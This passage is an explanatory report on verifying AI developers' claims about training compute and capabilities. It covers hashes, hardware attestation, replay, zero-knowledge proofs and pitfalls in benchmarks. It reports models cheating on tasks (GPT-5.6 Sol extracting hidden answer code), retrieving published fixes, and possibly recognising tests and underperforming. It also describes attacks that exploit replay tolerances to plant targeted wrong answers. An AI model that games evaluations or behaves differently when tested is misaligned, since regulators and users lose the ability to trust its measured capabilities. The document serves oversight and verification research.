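An insurer or a business customer cannot compel a provider to disclose anything. It needs the developer's permission, preferably in a contract signed before training begins. The contract should have the provider send the records directly to the insurer or customer, and it should specify how long the provider keeps them. Otherwise, the provider might delete the power and traffic logs before anyone asks for them, and those logs could explain Brenner's missing 32 days. Amazon says it discloses customers' content only with their consent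 or when the law requires it, and Microsoft says it gives no government its encryption keys. A relying party therefore needs the cooperation of the developer whose statement it is checking to verify anything inside an encrypted job.

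## Proving facts about training with signed hardware reports and replayed computation

A cloud provider can count chips and hours, but it cannot see what an encrypted job computes. The developer can see this and could prove particular facts about a training run without handing over its data or weights (the model's parameters). Researchers have built several systems for doing this but have tested them only on training jobs far smaller than those the compute thresholds cover.

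The idea of policing large training runs this way took shape in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes an inspection system modelled on nuclear safeguards. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Every AI chip records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, so that a developer can't anticipate the recording and swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, containing the data in order, the settings and saved copies of the weights. An inspector who finds a fingerprint on a chip asks for the transcript of the run that produced it and reruns parts of that run. Inspectors use a register of chip owners to find out which chips exist.

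### Committing to a file without showing it

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If Brenner publishes the hash of its training data on 1 March, it commits itself to that data. An auditor who receives the file in June can recompute the hash, which won't match the published one if Brenner has changed even a single document.

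Brenner can also reveal one document at a time. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To show that one document out of a billion belonged to the data, Brenner gives the auditor that document and about 30 intermediate hashes, without revealing the other documents.

A commitment stops Brenner from rewriting the log after learning which parts the auditor wants to see, but it does not prove the log is true, since Brenner can hash a false log as easily as a real one. If the hashed fact is short, such as a token count, anyone could work it out by hashing likely numbers until one matched, so Brenner should add a long random string before hashing and reveal the string later.

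### What a chip can sign

Hardware attestation brings in evidence that the developer does not fully control. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. A report then takes four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it. The training program can add the hashes of the data and weights that it loads.
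2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the developer cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the key, and compares the software hashes with those of a program it has examined.

A hurried verifier is most likely to skip the last comparison, but without it, a valid signature shows only that some program ran on a genuine chip. The comparison tells the verifier which code ran on which bytes, but not what the bytes mean. If Brenner names a file "licensed news articles", the chip hashes the file's contents without checking that they match the name. Each report also covers only one chip. To support a compute figure, Brenner would need a program that counts operations, reports from all 8,192 chips, and some way of showing that it used no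 others.

Researchers have broken secure hardware before, and Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections.

Another obstacle is that the strongest version of attestation is slow and limited by memory. It runs the whole job inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model this way in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, and a task that normally took 7 seconds took 211. Large language models did not fit in the sealed memory. The researchers therefore let training run normally and use the sealed environment afterwards to check samples of the work.

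### Replaying part of a run

Training is a long series of small updates to a model's weights. Anyone who has a saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint), the data that came next and the training settings can repeat the updates and check whether they lead to the next checkpoint.

Suppose Brenner trains on its 7 trillion tokens in a million updates and saves a checkpoint every thousand, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. Brenner publishes hashes of the data, settings and starting weights before training begins, and a hash of each checkpoint as it goes. Once the last hash is public, the verifier picks segments at random. It should not start earlier because, as Jin and colleagues warn, a provider that watches audits during training may learn which parts the verifier tends to check. For each segment, Brenner supplies the checkpoints at its start and end and the data used between them. The verifier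 checks these against the hashes, reruns the thousand updates and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

If a share *f* of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f. The chance that *k* replays all land on honest segments is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

detection chance = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of segments are false, the chance that 60 replays all miss them is 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the verifier has a 95% chance of catching Brenner. This formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. Replaying 60 of Brenner's segments takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 6% of the original run, or just under two days on Brenner's own cluster. If Brenner saved ten times as many checkpoints, the same 60 replays would take 0.6% of the original compute. But each copy of its 200 billion weights takes 400 gigabytes at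 two bytes per weight, so its storage would grow from 400 terabytes to 4,000, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

The formula gives a much lower chance of detection when few segments are false. If only one of 1,000 segments is false, the verifier has a 6% chance of finding it with 60 replays and would need 950 for a 95% chance. A developer that wants to understate its compute may need only one false segment. If Brenner trained for 60 days and declares 30, it can submit genuine checkpoints from the first 15 days and the last 15, and present the month in between as one ordinary segment. Spreading the missing month over more segments would give the verifier more false ones to find.

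Replaying randomly chosen segments is therefore not enough to verify compute declarations. A verifier with access to all the checkpoints can calculate how far the weights moved in each segment without retraining, then replay the segments with the largest changes as well as a random sample. A month of training squeezed into one segment should stand out. Brenner could instead leave out the first month and present a half-trained model as its starting point. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to generate their starting weights from a public random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them.

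A determined developer might also forge the checkpoints. Replay began with proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help model owners prove they had trained their models. They assumed the forger would be a thief who has the finished model but no training record. A developer hiding a violation has the complete record and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. Other researchers have since forged proof-of-learning records, and Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work. Until one exists, he suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

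### Why honest replays disagree

Comparing the results at the end of a replay is hard because two different chips can run the same training and get different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters, and different chips add in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, starting from 10.02, the total changes by about two millionths depending on which of the other two numbers is added first. The two totals lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so in a 16-bit format one becomes 23.391 and the other 23.375. Such differences accumulate over a long training run.

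Hashes are useless for this comparison because the slightest difference changes them completely. Most verifiers therefore accept a replayed result if it is close enough to the developer's, and a dishonest developer can exploit whatever margin they allow. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested such an attack by slightly altering the updates to push a model towards chosen wrong answers, while staying within a proof-of-learning tolerance based on the overall distance between two sets of weights. None of the attacks on the language model Qwen3-4B succeeded with a checkpoint after every update, but 31% succeeded with 400 updates between checkpoints, and all succeeded with 2,000. The researchers chose questions on which the model was already close to changing its answer, so these rates overstate the danger for typical questions. But ordinary testing would probably miss the change. A similar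 attack on an image model changed all ten targeted answers while overall accuracy went from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Su and colleagues replace the single distance with a set of limits covering differences from the smallest to the largest. To set them, they run honest training on several types of chip and record how much the gradients (the directions in which each update moves the weights) differ. They triple the resulting limits as a safety margin. None of the attacks they tried succeeded within these limits, and in most tests honest work failed the check less than 0.5% of the time. Because the limits are empirical, they may not hold for a very different model or chip.

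Srivastava and colleagues remove the disagreement by having the trainer calculate in a more precise format and log which way it rounded in doubtful cases, so that an auditor can copy those choices. They obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. The auditor can then compare hashes, and if the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs diverged. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge would have to recompute only the disputed segment. But the auditor has to rerun the entire training first, and the largest model in their experiments was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

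How much a tolerance matters depends on the declaration. A fairly loose tolerance is acceptable for a compute figure, because a month of training is far too large to be mistaken for rounding error. Small deviations are a concern when the claim is that a model contains no hidden behaviour, because they can produce it.

### Three systems from 2026

Jin and colleagues built AFTune for customers who hire a provider to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. The provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few updates, and sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of each block. Later, the customer chooses some blocks, and a sealed processor on the provider's side recomputes them and reports only whether they match. Attestation shows that the check was genuine, and the weights stay secret. In one calculation, checking 5% of the blocks would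 give the customer an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the updates. But the records take up a lot of storage, roughly 90 to 150 terabytes for a million training examples at the rates measured for the largest model.

OVIG, the system from Su and colleagues, also concerns hired providers. A committee replays randomly chosen segments, and the provider loses a deposit if one fails. The deposit must be larger if the committee checks fewer segments. In the researchers' example, it is about $490 if the committee checks 5% of the segments and about $2,440 if it checks 1%. The committee sees the training data, which most developers would refuse to allow.

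*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) addresses the case closest to a developer's declaration, in which the company that trains the model from scratch is under suspicion. After every update, the system computes a much smaller summary of the weights, hashes it and adds it to a signed chain. It also reruns a random 1% of updates. A false update that left the summary unchanged would have to alter a large number of weights, which makes it easier for a replay to catch. A verifier who can inspect the weights and data can establish whether a particular text was in the training data.

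| System | What a verifier can check | Added cost in tests | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, March 2026 | Whether a provider fine-tuned or ran a model as agreed | 11% to 28% more training time, before any checks | 14 billion parameters |
| Su and colleagues, June 2026 | Whether a provider followed the agreed training procedure | 14.3% more computation, including checks on 5% of segments | 4 billion parameters, of which 24.9 million were trained |
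| Liu and Sharma, September 2026 | Which data went into pre-training | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, including replays of 1% of updates | 2.02 billion parameters |

The percentages, though they look manageable, come from tiny training jobs. Liu and Sharma timed their largest model on two chips over 100 million tokens. By the parameter formula, that is about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly one eight-millionth of the EU's threshold. None of the three teams set out to prove a compute total, although a complete chain of updates would give the update count needed to calculate one.

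Liu and Sharma's system also depends on the questionable assumption that a developer cannot decipher or alter a program running on its own machine if the code is deliberately obscure. They use such a program to sign the chain because it keeps costs down. This may be good enough for the research leaderboard they have set up, but a company trying to avoid a legal threshold would have much more money and motivation to reverse-engineer the program.

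### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not have to trust either an obscure program or a sealed processor. The proof is a short piece of data that lets anyone check that a statement about hidden information is true without seeing the information. Brenner could prove that running a committed program on committed data produced weights with a certain hash. The verifier would need only the hashes and the proof, and a false statement would have a negligible chance of passing.

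The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a great deal of computation, because the developer has to translate the arithmetic into a huge system of equations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang survey the existing systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The fastest takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and another needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited form of fine-tuning. They cite an estimate that proving a full training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, Brenner's 30 days would become 41,000 years on the same hardware. Existing systems also convert the model to simpler arithmetic first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

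The paper, published in June 2026, proposes proving only samples of the computation. The developer commits to its data, model design and starting weights, and hashes intermediate results throughout training. When an auditor challenges a step, the developer recomputes it and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the result are correct. The chance of missing errors is calculated as it is for replay, so if 1% of the numbers are wrong, 4,605 samples have about a 10^−20 chance of missing all of them.

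The hashes alone could describe a training run that never took place, so the auditor also attaches its own device to the network cables between servers and records hashes of the traffic. The developer then has to show that its committed results match that traffic. Even this mostly mathematical scheme therefore requires someone to install equipment in the data centre.

This proposal addresses compute thresholds more directly than the others. Before training, the developer commits to a maximum number of operations. Each proof includes a running total, and no valid proof can exist for a step that takes the total over the maximum. Brenner could commit to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a regulator could then verify that the run stayed below the EU's threshold without learning how the model works.

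The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. Brenner could therefore obtain a valid proof for its pre-training but have no proof of the other work that takes its model over the EU's threshold.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because it requires chips to produce identical results every time. They have not built it, and they list 13 unsolved problems. They say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass that computes each update, for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof of the chips' actual arithmetic, since they describe earlier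 systems that proved training steps for larger models in simplified form. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they say they will have to redesign the protocol.

### Tying a test score to one model

The same tools can show which model produced a test score. A developer could test one model and sell another that is cheaper to run, and customers would have trouble noticing. Independent testing is also difficult because developers do not want to share their weights, and testers do not want to reveal questions that developers could use for training.

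Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. An evaluation could then work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. The tester publishes a hash of the questions, the marking rules and the test settings.
2. Each loads its files into the cluster, which recomputes the hashes to confirm that the files are the right ones.
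3. The cluster runs the test, signs the score together with both hashes, releases nothing else and erases the files.

Anyone can now confirm that the score belongs to the model with that hash. If the developer's training record ends in the same hash, the compute figure and the score describe the same model. A system like Liu and Sharma's could add evidence that the training data did not include the test questions, if the tester eventually reveals those questions.

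A customer who uses the model through the developer's interface still cannot see which weights produce the answers. AFTune also lets a provider commit to the intermediate values behind each answer, so that the customer can have some of them recomputed. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for these checks. With a common 16-bit format, ordinary differences between machines were large enough to hide deliberate changes to an answer, although a provider would rarely have time to work out such a change while the customer waits. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show which weights produced an answer, without sealed hardware, but for one system designed to certify evaluations, the largest model that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list had 250,000 parameters.

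A signed score does not show whether the test measures the capability in question, or whether the developer ran other tests and did not disclose them. The cluster could number its reports for each model so that readers would notice a missing one, but the developer could still run tests elsewhere first and repeat only the favourable ones on the cluster.

### Other chips and the companies that make them

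All these proofs cover only work that the developer has chosen to declare. A developer could prove one run flawlessly and carry out a second one on other chips. Finding undeclared runs still starts with searching for large clusters. Shavit's scheme tries to close this gap by inspecting chips directly, using the same formula as replay.

A company with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 3,800 of them, or 3.8%, running at full speed for 30 days to complete a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,800 will hold at least one after a month. An inspector who picks a chip at random therefore has a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and inspecting 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds a fingerprint. Shavit's figure is 771 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, which is about 30 times smaller,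 it rises to 24,300 chips a year.

The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the chosen limit, because a fingerprint from the first half could belong to a run that stopped before exceeding the limit. For worldwide inspections, Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that inspectors would have to check 232,000 a year to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

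The inspectors would need a complete register of chips, which governments have not yet created. They would also have to exempt some chips, because Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Many chips sold before 2023 also lack the necessary security features. However, physical inspection has one clear advantage over remote reports, because most ways of tampering with a chip damage it, and an inspector holding the chip can look for the damage.

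Signed reports also depend on the company that makes the chip, since it writes the built-in software and controls the keys. Shavit warns that a chip maker could collude with a developer to disable the recording. This risk is greater when the chip maker is also the developer. Google designs the TPU chips it trains its models on, so a signed report about that training would rest on keys Google controls. Publishing the design of the security components would help by letting outsiders look for back doors. Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use a shared open design called Caliptra. A government that distrusts American companies may still want proof that the chips in the data centre match the published design.

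### How long until anyone can use this

Some researchers want to build verification into the hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design that James Petrie and Onni Aarne described in 2025, would place a secure processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor the chip and could block any job that breaks an agreed rule, such as a limit on training compute. It could therefore prevent violations that replay can only detect afterwards. The design is called flexible because the parties could update the rules without replacing the chips.

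Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that specialised verification chips will take six to ten years to develop, which from June 2026 means 2032 to 2036. They expect flexible guarantees to take longer, because countries would have to agree on the design. They estimate that their own zero-knowledge scheme will take about 36 months, or until mid-2029.

The comparison makes their proposal look better than it should. The longer estimate includes certification and installation throughout the data centre, while the shorter one ends with a deployable proof of concept for dense pre-training. The shorter estimate also depends on solving most of the 13 open problems on time, and they have an obvious interest in the result. Liu and Sharma, by contrast, consider their system ready now for academic and open-weight models, which seems fair for models of the size they tested and for trainers with little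 reason to attack it.

A relying party that has to decide this year will not receive a compute figure for a frontier model that has been verified by replay or mathematical proof. It can still ask for the record-keeping that later verification would need, which requires almost no resources. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible companies start publishing hashed transcripts of their large training runs. A contract could require the developer to publish hashes of its data, settings and starting seed before training, hash each checkpoint during the run, and keep the checkpoints for several years. Once the methods are ready, a verifier could replay the run using records that the developer fixed before it knew what the verifier would check.

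## Judging statements about what a model can and cannot do

A completed training run used a definite number of operations, even if nobody outside the company can establish the figure. A statement that a model can or cannot do something is instead a prediction about what will happen when people use it, based on tests under particular conditions. A developer can therefore report the tests honestly and still mislead a reader whose conditions are different.

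### What changes a score besides the model

Suppose Brenner wants to declare how well its model repairs software. It gives the model 100 faulty programs and counts how many work afterwards. Before the test starts, Brenner's engineers make several choices that affect the count.

Testers decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They could type one plain request, or spend weeks on better instructions, worked examples and extra training. They also choose a harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The harness determines which tools the model can use, such as a program for running code, and how much of its earlier work it can still see after a hundred steps.

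A model's success rate also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. If it repairs a certain program in 20% of attempts, it has an 89% chance of repairing it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). Brenner could accurately report either number. The 89% is relevant to a user who can tell which repair works, for example by running the program. A doctor who gets ten different diagnoses from a model usually has no such check, so the single-attempt success rate is more realistic for her.

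Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. An automatic check may reject a correct bug fix because the model named a function differently than the original programmers did, or accept one that fixes only half the problem.

A usable statement about capability has to specify all of these conditions.

| What to state | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, with or without its safeguards | Customers receive a different version from the one that took the test |
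| Version of the test, and which set of tasks | The model may have seen public tasks in training, and publishers correct faulty ones |
| Harness, including tools and memory | Readers compare scores from different set-ups |
| Attempts per task, and how the developer combined them | The best of ten attempts looks like a first try |
| Elicitation effort: prompts, staff time, tokens, extra training | A low score reflects a half-hearted test |
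| Date of the test | Better tools have since made the result obsolete |
| Who ran the test, and who chose which results to publish | Readers mistake the developer's own result for an outsider's |

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several outside evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary disclosure standard that includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR also found that developers' own reports can lack detail about how they obtained their results.

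### Scores that are too high

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and humans can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's Astra model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, so memory made far more difference than extra reasoning.

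Both figures are accurate. The standard harness tests every developer's model in the same way, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. The adapter is closer to what customers get if they build on OpenAI's own interface with the same settings. A regulator worried about misuse should look at the higher score, since a capable attacker would choose the better set-up.

The mistake was to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 99.9% figure spread alongside a score of 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does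 not claim that Astra matches humans in general.

Sometimes the test is faulty. SWE-bench Pro measures programming with tasks taken from real software projects. The model must make a change that the project's programmers once made, and hidden tests check the result. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

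Most of the flaws lower scores. For example, some hidden tests reject correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention. But the engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the set was tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. Leaving those tasks aside, about a quarter of the set is unfair to the model. A model that solved every fair task would score about 75%, while the leading models score above 80%.

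The 75% figure is not a strict ceiling, because a model can sometimes guess an unstated detail, remember the answer from training or look it up. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable and suggests that memorisation is one way to pass them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

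Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog and a weaker source, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking anything up. The 73.0% is the better guide to how the model will handle a customer's private code, because the fixes for that code haven't been published.

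Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is the simplest example of a developer advertising a score that belonged to another model. Meta advertised a score of 1417, which placed second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release, as its announcement mentioned in small print. When LMArena ranked the version people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

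*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Publishing only the best of many results inflates the score even if every test is fair. If 27 equally good models each had a typical measurement error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Readers should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried, as well as which one produced the score.

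### What 30 failures show

An inflated programming score may cost a customer money, but if a developer understates a model's ability to help build weapons, it may release the model without safeguards that everyone else depends on. Developers have less reason to look for mistakes that make a dangerous model seem harmless.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which a developer had reason to question a low score. GPT-5.6 Sol's results puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had done well at other games. They read its attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. After they changed both settings, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth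 as much output.

OpenAI had a product to defend, and it recommends that others use the same settings. A developer hopes its model will fail a weapons test, so when the model does fail, the developer could easily miss a similar fault in the test harness.

Even with a perfect harness, a model capable of a task can fail it by chance. Suppose Brenner's model fails a dangerous task 30 times in a row. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)^30. This equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A model that succeeds almost one time in ten would thus appear harmless in about one such test out of 20. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three: after *n* failures and no successes, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

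| Failures without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column matters because an attacker can usually try again. Brenner's 30 failures would reassure somebody worried about a single careless request, but not somebody worried about a patient group with an automated script. The group would still have to recognise a success, which may be difficult if checking an answer requires a laboratory.

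The rule accounts only for bad luck. If all 30 attempts used the same poor instructions, or a harness that kept deleting the model's reasoning, 3,000 attempts would probably fail as well. The attempts also have to represent the tasks that matter. Thirty failures at one task are weak evidence about a slightly different one, and a model that fails a task but gets nine of its ten steps right may still give a skilled person all the help they need.

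### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

When the nonprofit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, scoring was a bigger problem than chance. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer, and the estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. METR had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same harness.

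| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its usual rule underestimates the model if it could have done the work but took a shortcut, which Cursor's experiment suggests may be common. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, though the ability to find them also matters to anyone worried about hacking. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

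A developer could accurately cite METR's 11.3-hour result to reassure a regulator or its 270-hour result to impress customers. Anyone relying on the developer's claim should ask for all three results and, if the decision concerns safety, plan for the possibility that the lowest is wrong.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is not fully independent confirmation of OpenAI's own assessment, because both rely on some of the same evidence from OpenAI.

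### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

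The card's executive summary gives as a reason that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The finding for Opus 5.5 therefore depends partly on how sound the finding for Mythos 5.1 is.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists four weaknesses: poor ideas for anything new, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would notice. The evidence came largely from specialists who worked with the model and rated its help. The biologists' median score meant that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two rated it as equal to its predecessor, and one gave it zero. This wide disagreement suggests that the ratings depended heavily on who was asking the questions or how they asked them.

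Automated tests supplemented the ratings. One compared the model's results in analysing and designing RNA sequences with those of 57 skilled people. Safety training sometimes makes a model refuse such work, which lowers its score, so Anthropic ran some of the other tests on an earlier version without that training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

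*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees from the public evidence that the model is unlikely to reach CB-2, but raises concerns about the testing. The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part. They also estimate that the people in the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources. The model had a million tokens, worth about $50, while each person had two or three hours, at specialist wages of $150 to $250 an hour. More tokens often help models solve difficult problems, so the model may have scored below its ability. The reviewers want Anthropic to raise the token budget or show how the score changes with it.

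Even a bigger test would be a stand-in for the real task, because nobody can responsibly let a team try to build a new weapon to see whether a model helps. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verified score below a limit still needs a separate analysis of whether the limit addresses the real concern. For a claim that a model cannot do something, the most convincing stand-in is a necessary step that is easier than the whole project. A model that fails such a step despite generous help will fail the project, whereas failing a step that a team could do another way is much weaker evidence.

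There is little outside confirmation of the CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outsiders who tested the model before release. But METR (2026) covered only AI research, with five tasks over ten business days, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. The system card's executive summary cites external testing to support its conclusion on AI research, but not its conclusion on CB-2. For Mythos 5.1, Frontier Design Group helped run an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise defences against engineered pathogens. The exercise provided evidence for Anthropic's judgement but was not a separate judgement. The LessWrong reviewers found no sign that any outsider with access to the unpublished data had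 assessed the Mythos 5.1 finding. Their own review is therefore the nearest thing to outside confirmation, and it concerns Mythos 5.1, the earlier model.

A relying party should also check which wording of the threshold applies. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic replaced this with a test of whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, so "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing in documents from before and after the change.

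Although Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Those safeguards would still be in place if the finding were wrong, so a regulator could reasonably spend more time checking whether they work than whether the model crosses the threshold.

### When the model recognises the test

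All of this assumes that a model tries equally hard whether or not it is being tested, but a model that picks up signs of a test may behave more cautiously or do worse than it could. Safety training can have this effect without any plan on the model's part. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

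A clean test result deserves less weight if the model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test would reveal it 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. If the model recognises tests often enough to reduce the detection rate to 50%, the same result leaves an 11% chance. Weak elicitation also lowers the detection rate, so the regulator can make the same adjustment without knowing why a model might underperform.

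Regulators faced this problem with carmakers long before they faced it with AI developers. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust gases from three diesel cars in California. The engineers put portable analysers in the cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and through hills. They also drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. For comparison, they ran the Passat and a Volkswagen Jetta through the standard test on rollers in a state laboratory.

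Both Volkswagens met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment or the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

The engineers published these figures in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that did little. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next models, it admitted that its software ran the full emission controls only when it detected a laboratory test. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

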